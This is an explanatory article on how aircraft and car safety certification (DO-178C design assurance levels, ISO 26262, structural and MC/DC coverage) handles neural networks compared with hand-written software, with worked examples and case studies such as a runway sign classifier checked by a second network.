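# How Safety Certification Treats Neural Networks and Conventional Software in Aircraft and Cars

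## How software in aircraft and cars is certified

Safety certification is how a manufacturer shows that a product poses no unacceptable risk to the people who use it or live around it. In aircraft and cars, a growing part of this work concerns software. Computers move an airliner's control surfaces and meter fuel to its engines, and in cars they apply the brakes and fire the airbags. The rules for such software were developed for programs that engineers design from written requirements and that a reviewer can read line by line. A neural network instead gets its behaviour from example data, and a reviewer can learn little from reading the numbers inside it. Manufacturers still want to use neural networks because these networks do far better than hand-written programs at tasks such as finding a runway in a camera image.

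*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes all certification as the scrutiny of an argument, in which evidence about a system has to justify claims about its safety. The aviation and car industries build that argument in much the same way. Engineers identify hazards and rate how serious each one is. The rating determines an assurance level, which sets how much evidence the software needs.

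### From hazard to evidence

In aviation, engineers start by working out what would happen if each of the aeroplane's functions, such as holding altitude or warning of a stall, stopped, worked incorrectly, or activated when it shouldn't. Incorrect or unwanted operation is often more dangerous than a function stopping. For large aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts the consequences into five classes and limits how probable each may be.

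| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour, roughly | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
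| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³), with no proof required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

The limits come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to comply with the safety rule for aircraft systems. In aviation, a component's design assurance level (DAL) determines how much evidence it needs. The same failure can require a different level on a different aircraft. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a plan for approving machine learning in aircraft, level D may be enough for a system on a small drone even if its failure could lead to loss of control.

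The figure of one in a billion dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That allowed a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system faults together. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. Rushby reports another derivation. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten catastrophic failure conditions each, and none of these should occur in the life of the fleet, the allowed rate for each condition is again about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

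Production runs now reach thousands of aircraft, so the assumptions in that calculation are long out of date. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service, but it does not treat the number as sufficient. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable an engineer calculates the failure to be, and an applicant cannot rely on such a calculation if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

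Car makers follow ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). Engineers use it to assign each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. They rate the hazard for severity (how badly it could injure someone), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm). How often the system fails does not affect the grade. If the steering locks at motorway speed, the crash could kill, cars routinely travel at that speed, and hardly any driver could recover. All three ratings are at their maximum, which gives ASIL D, the grade that EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* also gives for steering. If the steering only became heavy and most drivers could still hold the lane, the controllability rating would drop a step and the grade would fall to C.

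The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), applied the procedure to a generic system that keeps a car centred in its lane. Its analysts searched for hazards by combining every function with a set of guidewords, such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "not requested". They then turned each hazard into a safety goal for the whole vehicle. Each goal has the same ASIL as its hazard, or the strictest ASIL if it covers several hazards. The requirements on individual components follow from these goals.

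### Why software gets a level of rigour and not a failure rate

For a pump or a relay, an engineer can check a failure budget of 10⁻⁹ by combining measured failure rates. Physical parts corrode, crack and vary slightly in manufacture. Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that software has no such failure mechanisms. Its faults come from mistakes in the requirements, design or code, so they are already present when the program is installed. The program will fail whenever the circumstances that expose a fault recur. The paper quotes DO-178C, the aviation software standard, which says that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

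One example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it runs continuously from 1 March 2016, it will have logged 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. It will fail the next day, although anyone who treated those hours as independent trials would have had great confidence in it.

Engineers used to find design mistakes by inspecting a system directly and testing it exhaustively, which still works for simple devices. The FAA explains that this fails for a complex system because engineers can't list all its states, or there are too many to test. Regulators therefore accept *development assurance*, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe a failure would be, the more rigorous this work must be. DO-178B, the edition before the current one, set 66 objectives for software at level A and 28 at level D.

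Daniels and Tudor report that Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood dispute this reasoning. They agree that a program always fails in the same circumstances, but add that nobody knows when those circumstances will arise, so failures look random from outside and probability applies to them. IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, recommends statistical testing on this basis. Ladkin and Littlewood have a good case if the tests sample the conditions that the software will meet in service. But the leap-year program shows how easily a sample can miss something, and a target of 10⁻⁹ would require more hours of testing than is feasible.

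In aviation, the limits in the table are failure rates, but the evidence behind each level concerns correctness. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is unclear why more evidence of correctness should lower the failure rate. He favours an explanation, proposed by Littlewood and others, that more rigorous work raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Whether software is perfect depends on what its requirements should have been, which may differ from the written requirements.

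Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error, though he credited this partly to the industry's experience and slow pace of change. In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, software pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The software behaved much as its designers had specified, so the mistake was in the requirements, where Rushby expected most software errors to be.

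### Who approves and who writes the standards

The FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve aircraft, but industry bodies write the Standards they rely on. RTCA, a US industry body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, wrote DO-178C, which is called ED-12C in Europe. SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes the guidelines for assessing the safety of whole aircraft systems, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the standards for cars. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that the aviation documents have no legal force of their own. They matter because regulators recognise them as a *means of compliance*, an accepted method of showing that a product meets a rule.

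The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as one acceptable means of compliance and allows for others. An applicant who chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. Under the European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), an applicant may propose an alternative, which must make the software equally safe and needs EASA's approval for the particular product. The law therefore does not forbid software that cannot satisfy DO-178C, but its developer must persuade the regulator that other evidence is as good. Rushby observes that DO-178C does not state the purpose of most of its objectives, which makes it difficult to show that a new method serves the same purpose.

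The aviation authority approves software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, because a program is safe or dangerous only through what it controls. At the start of a project, the authority consults the manufacturer and decides which regulations apply and whether the design needs special conditions. The manufacturer then proposes its means of compliance. In the United States, the manufacturers' own engineers, approved by the FAA, do much of the checking.

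European car makers work under a similar principle, called *type approval*. Authorities in the EU verify that a vehicle type complies before anyone may market it, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. The United States has no type approval for cars. NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2025) states that the manufacturer itself certifies that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and must exercise "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA has run compliance tests since 1968, and manufacturers must notify the agency and owners of safety defects and remedy them.

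An aircraft maker that uses a neural network has to agree with a regulator on how to show that the network is safe before the aircraft can enter service. By contrast, an American car maker can put a car with a neural network on the road without any federal agency having accepted its safety argument, and the self-certification scheme does not require it to follow ISO 26262.

### Neural networks, weights and training

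A neural network is a large amount of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and commonly replaces a negative total with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Engineers arrange many such units in layers, so the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. In a network that detects runways, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and the last might give the positions of the runway's corners.

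Engineers choose a neural network's layout, and a training program sets its weights. The weights start out more or less arbitrary. The program runs the network on examples with known right answers, measures the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Suppose a network had a single weight w and computed w × x. For an input of 2 the right answer is 6, but with w at 1 the network gives 2. Raising w reduces the error, and after enough small steps w settles at 3. Real training adjusts millions of weights at once, over many examples. The aim is *generalisation*, meaning good performance on inputs that were not in the training data.

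Conventional flight software contains numerical parameters too. Durand and colleagues mention the yaw controller, which steadies an aircraft's nose from side to side, and the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position from noisy sensors. Engineers derive the parameters of such software from physics or from requirements and can explain each value. A neural network's values come from training, and different inputs use different subsets of them, so nobody can trace what a single weight contributes to the output. The FAA describes the implementation as "learned, rather than designed". Designers normally derive detailed requirements from general ones and justify each step. They cannot complete this process for a network, because the most detailed description of what the software should do is the trained network itself.

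The FAA calls a neural network "learned" if its weights stay fixed in service and "learning" if they continue to change. A learned network can go through assurance once, as part of the design. Its developer may collect flight data and train a better version, but each new version needs assurance again, which limits how often the network can be updated. If a network keeps learning in service, nobody can check each version before it is used, and the changes may make it worse. The FAA regards such systems as a research topic that may need new regulations. Durand and colleagues exclude them from their certification proposal because the aircraft would be running a model that nobody had verified.

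### Where the line runs between learned and designed

A *designed component* is software whose behaviour people specify in requirements and then write or generate as code that others can trace to those requirements. A *learned component* is software whose behaviour depends on parameters fitted to data. In aircraft and cars, it is usually a neural network with parameters frozen before installation.

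Tools now generate much of the code that runs on aircraft. An engineer draws a controller as a diagram of blocks (a filter, a sum, a limit), and a tool turns the diagram into code. Engineers call the diagram a model, but it is different from a machine learning model. Someone chose each block to meet a requirement, and a reviewer can trace the requirement to the block and then to the code. Code generated this way is a designed component, and DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, covers it. The FAA allows simulation of the diagram to replace some reviews if the applicant justifies each substitution in detail.

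An engine map is a table that gives, for instance, the amount of fuel to inject at each combination of engine speed and load. Engineers fill it in by running an engine on a test bench and adjusting the entries until the engine performs well. Because the entries are fitted to data, the map is a learned component by the definition above, though a less obvious one. It still causes certifiers little trouble. DO-178C has a category for such tables, the "parameter data item", meaning data that changes what a program does without changing its code. Each entry is an amount of fuel at a known operating point, so an engineer can compare it with its neighbours and with physical limits, and can repeat the measurement behind it.

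A developer could store a neural network's weights in the same sort of file, but no requirement would state what each weight should be, and a reviewer could not recognise a wrong value. Fitting software to data does not necessarily rule out conventional certification, as the engine map shows. Certification becomes difficult when the individual fitted numbers no longer represent anything an engineer can check.

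## What DO-178C asks of written code, and what a trained network cannot show

Under DO-178C, engineers turn the requirements of an aircraft system into software requirements, then a design, then code, and someone checks the result of each step against the one before. The standard sets out these duties as *objectives*, and the design assurance level determines how many of them a developer must meet. A neural network can meet many of them, but it falls short mainly where a person has to relate one small piece of the program to the reason it is there.

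### From requirement to code

Take a warning that sounds when a pilot is about to land with the wheels up. The developer first writes *high-level requirements*, which state what the software must do. Here, it must sound the warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up, and whenever the crew press a test button. *Low-level requirements* then add the detail a programmer needs, such as which altimeter signal to read and how often. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, quote the standard's test for whether there is enough detail: a programmer must be able to write the code from these requirements "without further information". The developer also defines an architecture, meaning the parts of the program and the data they exchange. The resulting code might contain this line:

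warning := (gear_up and altitude < 500) or test_button

Some requirements appear only during this work. For example, the engineers might decide that the program should use the last good altimeter reading for one second if the signal drops out. The aircraft-level requirements don't include this, so the safety assessment has not considered it. DO-178C calls it a *derived requirement*. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide to what changed in the current edition, developers must pass derived requirements to the system engineers as well as the safety assessors.

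Traceability links requirements to the code that implements them. In an example from Aravantinos and Diehl, a trace is a comment above a function that gives the number of a requirement. The comment proves nothing by itself, but writing it makes an engineer think about why the function exists. If no requirement fits, the function may be unnecessary or do something nobody wanted. If a requirement has no code, someone probably forgot to implement it. Developers may work in any order, even adding the traces at the end, as long as the finished documents agree.

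Tests are also based on the requirements. Some use normal inputs, and others, called robustness tests, use abnormal ones such as a negative altitude. The developer traces each requirement to its test cases, the procedures for running them and the results.

### How many objectives apply at each level

Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists 71 objectives for level A software, where a failure could be catastrophic, and fewer at each level below.

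| Level | Objectives | Main items dropped compared with the level above |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | None |
| B | 69 | The strictest measure of structural coverage, and checks on machine code that the compiler adds |
| C | 62 | Coverage of both outcomes of each decision, and some reviews, such as whether requirements suit the target computer |
| D | 26 | Low-level requirements, nearly all reviews of design and code, and structural coverage |

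The number of objectives drops most between levels C and D. The previous edition still had level D objectives for producing low-level requirements and source code, and DO-178C removed them. A level D program still has source code, but its developer earns approval mainly by writing sound high-level requirements, testing the finished program against them and keeping good records. At level C and above, the developer also has to account for the program's internal design and code.

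### Why developers measure structural coverage

Tests based on requirements show whether a program does what it is required to do, but they can easily miss anything else it does. Suppose a programmer left in a line of code that silences the gear warning when a maintenance flag is on. No requirement mentions the flag, so no test sets it, and every test passes.

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code ran during the requirements-based tests. The silencing line would show up as code that never ran. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) quotes the official explanation. DO-178B's drafters realised that requirements-based testing could not provide enough evidence about unintended functions, and structural coverage was a technically feasible way to add some.

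When the analysis finds code that no test has reached, the developer has to find out why. The tests may be incomplete, or a requirement may be missing. The code may also be *extraneous*, meaning that it traces to no requirement, or it may be intended for another configuration of the aircraft. The developer is not allowed to derive a test from the code itself, because the expected result would tend to be whatever the program already does, and the test could never reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot.

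DO-178C uses three measures. *Statement coverage*, for levels A to C, requires every statement to run at least once. It is weak, as Hayhurst and colleagues show with two lines of code:

if (x > 1) and (y = 0) then z := z / x

if (z = 2) or (y > 1) then z := z + 1

A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs both assignments. It would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line. *Decision coverage*, required for levels A and B, means that every decision must come out both true and false. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), required for level A only, means that the tests must also show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

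The gear warning has the form (A and B) or C. A means that the gear is up, B that the aircraft is below 500 feet, and C that someone is pressing the test button. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: gear up | B: below 500 ft | C: button pressed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
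| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, which shows that A can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. For a decision with n conditions, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. In a sample of five level A systems from 1995, two expressions had 36 conditions or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests per second would take almost 22 years, but MC/DC can be achieved with as few as 37 tests.

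MC/DC does not guarantee that the code is right. If the programmer misplaced a bracket and wrote A and (B or C), all four tests would still pass and would achieve MC/DC on the faulty line, but the test button would not work with the gear down. A tester who read the requirement carefully would test the button with the gear down and find the mistake. Coverage only measures how thorough the requirements-based tests are, so it depends on requirements that describe what the program should do.

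### The same measures on a small network

The neural network unit that replaces a negative total with zero is called a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. Here is a network with one input, x, and three ReLUs:

output = max(0, x − 5) − 2·max(0, x − 6) + max(0, x − 7)

Suppose the output controls an alarm and must be zero, keeping the alarm silent, for every x from 0 to 10. A tester tries x = 0 and x = 8, and both tests pass. At x = 0, all three ReLUs give zero, so the output is zero. At x = 8, the ReLUs give 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. Each test runs every line of the program, so statement coverage is complete. If each ReLU counts as a decision between passing a number on and replacing it with zero, the two tests take every decision both ways. Each decision has only one condition, so the tests also achieve MC/DC.

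But between 5 and 7 the output is above zero, with a peak of 1 at x = 6, and the alarm sounds. A programmer could have made the same mistake by hand:

if (x > 5) and (x < 7) then output := 1 − |x − 6|

The tests at 0 and 8 would not have run this assignment, so coverage analysis would have flagged it. In the network, the same unintended behaviour comes from lines that run on every input, so coverage analysis would not flag them.

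The problem is the same in large networks. The program that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, determine what the network does. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input ran all of a network's code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, also write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give full coverage. Replacing every weight with a random number would not change the coverage, so coverage does not indicate what the network learned.

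A stricter measure would count how many combinations of on and off ReLUs the tests cover. Only four can occur in the alarm network: all off for x up to 5, then one on, two on and all three on. One test of each would have exposed the fault. But 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these can never occur, and for a single layer of 300 ReLUs with five inputs, geometry limits the number to about 20 billion. That is still too many for most test programmes, and networks that process images have thousands of inputs. Coverage of a network's code is therefore either too easy to achieve to be meaningful or needs too many tests to be practical.

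### Neuron coverage

Researchers have looked for a measure in between. The best known is *neuron coverage*, which Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed in 2017 with a testing tool called DeepXplore. It is the share of a network's units, or neurons, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. A neuron that never exceeds the threshold is meant to correspond to a line of code that never ran.

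In the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe writes that activating every neuron is not difficult, "but not very meaningful either". In the alarm network, for example, the test at x = 8 activates all three neurons but does not reveal the fault, because the fault lies in how they combine.

Neuron coverage also lacks the connection to requirements that makes structural coverage useful. A programmer wrote the silencing line in the gear warning for some purpose, so an engineer who finds it can look for that purpose and decide whether it is legitimate. If a neuron stays inactive throughout the tests, the engineer has no such purpose to look for, because nobody assigned it one. No document states when the neuron should have been active, so adding a test that activates it does not show whether its role is legitimate.

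Other researchers have proposed stricter measures, including a version of MC/DC that treats the neurons of one layer as the conditions and a neuron in the next as the decision. In 2022, Dmitriev and colleagues judged many of the new methods to be at an early stage and found no overall account of how they would resolve the conflicts with existing standards. Two years later, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw had the same difficulty when they built a safety argument for their own network in *ML meets aerospace*. They listed the lack of any quantitative measure of sufficient test data as an unanswered objection to their argument. Neuron coverage may still help developers find inputs that cause a network to make errors, but it has not replaced structural coverage in certification.

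### Why no requirement leads to a weight

No requirement led to the number −2 in the alarm network, and a reviewer looking at that number alone could not call it right or wrong. It could be different without changing the network's output, provided other numbers changed to match, because 2·max(0, x − 6) equals max(0, 2x − 12) for every x. The network's behaviour depends on all its numbers together. A reader can work out that behaviour on paper and find the fault when there are three ReLUs, but nobody can do this for a network with thousands of ReLUs and an image as input.

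Aravantinos and Diehl argue that the difficulty starts before anyone trains the network. If engineers could break "find the runway in this image" into detailed requirements, they could program each part by hand and would not need a network. Developers use networks for tasks where decades of trying to program by hand have produced worse results. On this view, the difficulty comes from the task, and a network is only the usual way to handle such tasks. Goodloe similarly argues that engineers classifying pictures of birds may have gigabytes of examples, but that nobody knows how to write down what a hummingbird looks like.

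The argument holds for vision but not for every use of a network. Goodloe also describes networks that replace conventional programs, such as those that manage an aircraft's fuel, because the networks need less computing power. For these networks, engineers know what the output should be and can write precise requirements, which makes testing far more informative. They still cannot establish traceability, because training does not assign one group of weights to each requirement.

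High-level requirements and tests against them still apply to neural networks, but a failed test means something different. In conventional software, a failed test reveals a defect that someone has to resolve. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that a network cannot be expected to pass every test, because the tasks that need one can rarely be done perfectly. The requirement therefore has to state a success rate. In an example from Luettig and colleagues, a network must recognise an object with 98% probability. Testing can show that it does so on the test data. The developer must then show that failures in the other 2% of cases will not endanger the aircraft, and that the rate will hold on inputs outside the test data.

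### What a network does satisfy

Networks also have properties that help with certification. Goodloe notes that flight software normally avoids recursion and requests for extra memory while running, because both make a program's behaviour harder to bound. A typical image-recognition network needs neither. It performs the same number of multiplications and additions on every input, so its longest running time is easier to establish than that of a conventional program, which may take longer on some inputs than on others. Engineers at the autonomous flight company Xwing think developers can verify a network's speed, determinism and freedom from execution errors by traditional methods (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, 2023).

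The processor may complicate certification. Graphics chips run networks quickly, but Dmitriev and colleagues report that the existing certification guidance for these chips covers only their use in cockpit displays. Chips with several processing cores pose a separate certification problem, whatever software they run.

A network with frozen weights and deterministic code always gives the same output for the same input. Gariel and colleagues rely on this to argue that a developer can analyse the network before flight and expect the results to hold in the air. Repeatable outputs may still not be sensible, though, and they also warn that a network's answer can change suddenly between two nearly identical images.

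The developer also has to show that the network on the aircraft is the one that passed the tests. Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then transfer it to a much smaller one. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the two machines can subtly change the output. To address this, Luettig and colleagues used a script to export the weights into a C program, ran the program on a desktop computer with the training and validation data, and then tested it on the aircraft hardware with live measurements. This is ordinary software verification, because a network's arithmetic completely specifies the code that performs it, and reviewers can trace and test that code like any other.

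Configuration control, which means identifying and archiving every version of every item, works as well for weights and images as for source code. A machine learning project has more to record, including the training data, the settings and the random seed that fixed the starting weights. Aravantinos and Diehl say that developers easily lose track of which version of a data set produced which network. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a machine learning project can meet DO-178C's objectives for planning, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the authority at any level, including Level A.

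### Weights as parameter data items

DO-178C seems to allow a developer to certify a network's conventional code separately from its trained weights, which are the difficult part. The weights would count as *parameter data items*, a category that also covers engine maps, configuration tables and databases.

Weights are the same general kind of data, but they do not fit the rules for it. Under the FAA guide, the high-level requirements should describe the file's structure, each element's attributes and, where applicable, its value. A developer can state that a file holds 10,000 numbers between −4 and 4. Checking the file against that description can catch corruption, but 10,000 random numbers in the same range would also pass. The developer must also show that the file is "correct and complete", an objective that applies even at level D.

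DO-178C lets a developer verify the file separately from the program only under certain conditions, one of which is that the developer can verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters and impossible for a large network, so they do not use the category. If a network had two 8-bit inputs, a developer could run all 65,536 combinations and compare every output with the right one. But a network that takes a 10-by-10-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is too many to test.

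Luettig and colleagues did use the category, storing their network's weights and dimensions as parameter data items and treating the surrounding code as conventional software. Their system identifies the colour of the LEDs attached to an aircraft's lighting computer from the way voltage varies with current. The network was small, with one hidden layer and four colours to distinguish, and it made no errors on the training and validation data. When the researchers connected motors, or nothing at all, it still output a colour every time, mostly with complete confidence. On artificially aged LEDs it was right 83.3% of the time. The researchers had expected unfamiliar devices and added a second network to screen them out, and it detected the motors. Storing the weights as parameter data was a sensible way to organise the project, but no check on the file could have predicted these errors, which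 the researchers found by testing the network on inputs unlike its training data.

A developer can instead verify the weights and the program together. The condition for separate verification then does not apply, but the combined software is subject to the ordinary objectives, including those for traceability and structural coverage.

### What the industry concluded

Two industry groups examined these problems before any regulator had detailed guidance. AVSI (2020), an aerospace research cooperative, ran a project called AFE 87 on how machine learning would affect certification. It set out four questions:

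- What should an applicant have to demonstrate about the performance of a system that contains machine learning?
- How can anyone determine that training data is correct and complete?
- When does a change, for instance to a sensor, make retraining necessary, and how much?
- Can a simpler monitor keep every such system safe, however complex it is?

None of these concerns the reading of code. The questions about training data and retraining have no close equivalent in DO-178C.

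A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, then compared the existing standards with the way engineers develop machine learning. The two organizations published its Statement of Concerns in April 2021, SAE International as AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and EUROCAE as *ER-022* (2021). The document covers standards for software, hardware and whole systems, both in the air and on the ground. EUROCAE describes it as an analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used".

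The committee later summarised its findings in a presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). Existing standards assume a design that people can audit and trace to functional requirements, and a trained model does not provide one.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that AVSI and the joint committee both found traditional methods insufficient "on their own". The committee kept DO-178C for all the conventional software around a network. For the network itself, it began writing a new standard that adds objectives for data and training.

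### How far the existing rules can stretch

Dmitriev and colleagues observed that the Statement of Concerns did not go into individual objectives, so they went through DO-178C one objective at a time to see whether a network could be approved under the current rules. They propose training the network during system design, before software development formally begins. The software team then receives the finished network and treats it as the low-level requirements. It meets the standard's definition of low-level requirements because it fully specifies the arithmetic, so a programmer can write code from it without further information. DO-331, the supplement for software generated from diagrams, describes a similar arrangement.

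Reviewers can then trace the code to the network, but they can't check the network against the high-level requirements in the same way. DO-178C requires low-level requirements to be accurate, consistent and traceable. Reviewers normally establish this by reading them, which nobody can do with a list of weights. The researchers suggest running the network on test data instead, much as DO-331 accepts simulation of a diagram, with extra checks that the data is correct and complete. They acknowledge that this leaves the traceability and coverage problems unsolved.

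Aravantinos and Diehl would treat the training data, the network's layout and the training settings as the low-level requirements, since a training program needs these to produce the network. People can inspect images and settings, which is an advantage over weights. But training does not guarantee that the network will behave as the images suggest, whereas a programmer who follows a proper low-level requirement should produce code that does what it describes. They also found that tracing pictures to requirements becomes too coarse to be useful. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in towns, every picture of a town traces to it, so no picture has its own justification. They therefore propose dividing the domain into parts, such as roundabouts and one-way streets, and tracing each picture to one of them.

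At level D, none of this is necessary, because the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage do not apply. Dmitriev and colleagues found that a network with frozen weights could meet every remaining objective with standard methods. The result depends on how little DO-178C requires at that level, where a failure would only slightly increase the crew's workload.

Level C brings back the objectives that are hard for a neural network to meet. A later project, *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), worked through them for a network that recognises airport signs. It again treated the trained network as the low-level requirements and used test data to show that these agreed with the high-level requirements. It excluded statement coverage on the ground that the measure is not representative for a network. An applicant at level C would have to persuade the regulator to accept other evidence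 that the network does nothing unintended.

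## Neural networks put forward for approval so far

As of October 2025, no regulator had certified safety-critical AI for use in civil aviation, according to AOPA, an American association of pilots and aircraft owners. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expected to grant its first formal approvals by the end of that year, so this may have changed. Researchers and companies have taken several networks part of the way toward approval. They could rely mostly on DO-178C as it stands at level D, but have needed a special system design or a new kind of argument at the higher levels.

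### A runway sign reader at level D

The runway sign classifier is a hypothetical product that finds airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera while an aircraft taxis. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe three versions of it in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. The first reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, so a failure has little effect and level D is enough. The second warns the crew of a "do not enter" sign and brakes if they don't react, so it needs level C. The third helps steer an aircraft that taxis by itself and needs level B or A. All three use the same network, but the developer would have to give the regulator very different evidence for each.

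Dmitriev and colleagues found in 2021 that level D does not require a developer to trace weights or measure structural coverage. The only remaining coverage objective is to test every high-level requirement, and a developer can write these tests for a network as for any other program.

The classifier's high-level requirements were ordinary sentences and the training images. One sentence required the network to detect more than 95% of signs, and another required it to process each image within 100 milliseconds. Reviewers checked the images against the sentences. For traceability, the team sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements they covered.

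The team found no public collection of airport sign images, so it generated about 1,000 with a flight simulator and kept 500. It used 55% of these for training, 15% for checks during training and 30% for testing. It also added about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. A detection counted as correct if the network named the right type of sign and drew a box that overlapped the true one by more than half. Extra tests covered darkness, poor visibility and objects that had writing on them but were not signs.

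The network scored above 99% on only about 200 test images. The paper calls this precision, but the formula divides correct detections by the number of signs present, so a false detection in an image without a sign does not lower the score. At first, the network had done worse on the test images than on those used for checks during training. The team traced the errors to badly placed labels and to conditions with too few examples, corrected both, and retrained the network until it passed. These were sensible fixes, but they let the test images influence the network, so the final score probably overstates how well it would do on new images.

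Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that such a network can meet all the level D objectives. They assessed their own compliance and tested the network on a desktop computer, and their work was not part of an aircraft project, so no regulator has tested that conclusion.

### Two different networks for level C

To reach level C, *Runway Sign Classifier* added a second network, which different people built in a different way.

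| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, which first picks out likely regions and then classifies them |
| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Source of training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Programming language | MATLAB | Python |

A conventional program, the safety monitor, passes on the first network's answer only if both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. To compare places, it divides the area where the networks' boxes overlap by the total area they cover. If two boxes measure 10 by 10 pixels and one lies 5 pixels to the side of the other, they share 50 of the 150 pixels they cover. That gives 0.33, just above the threshold of 0.32, so the pair would pass. The researchers chose that threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the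 time. It therefore reflects how often the networks disagree and gives little indication of how much disagreement would be dangerous.

SAE International's guidelines for aircraft systems let a manufacturer develop two sufficiently independent components to one level below the system they serve, because a single mistake is then unlikely to make both fail. Each network could therefore stay at level D. The paper examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. The team met 14 directly and 4 by testing the trained network instead of the code that would run on the aircraft. For the other 5, including traceability of low-level requirements and statement coverage, it relied on the two-network design, arguing that if one network does something unintended, the other will disagree with it. This approach does not add to what is known about how either network works internally.

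This works only if the networks make different mistakes. If each misread 1% of signs and the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 1 sign in 10,000, and the monitor would still catch the cases where their wrong answers differed. But fog can confuse both networks at once, and then they could be wrong together on nearly 1% of signs. The paper reports how closely the two networks' boxes matched, but not how often both were wrong together, which matters more to the argument.

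The level C project also required its images to cover three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. A tool linked each image to its conditions and charted the coverage, so a reviewer could quickly spot a condition with too few images. These conditions can combine in 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 ways, but the first network's set had only 500 images, so at least 60% of the combinations never appeared. The distances also run only from 10 to 16 metres, although the system is supposed to recognise signs up to 75 metres away.

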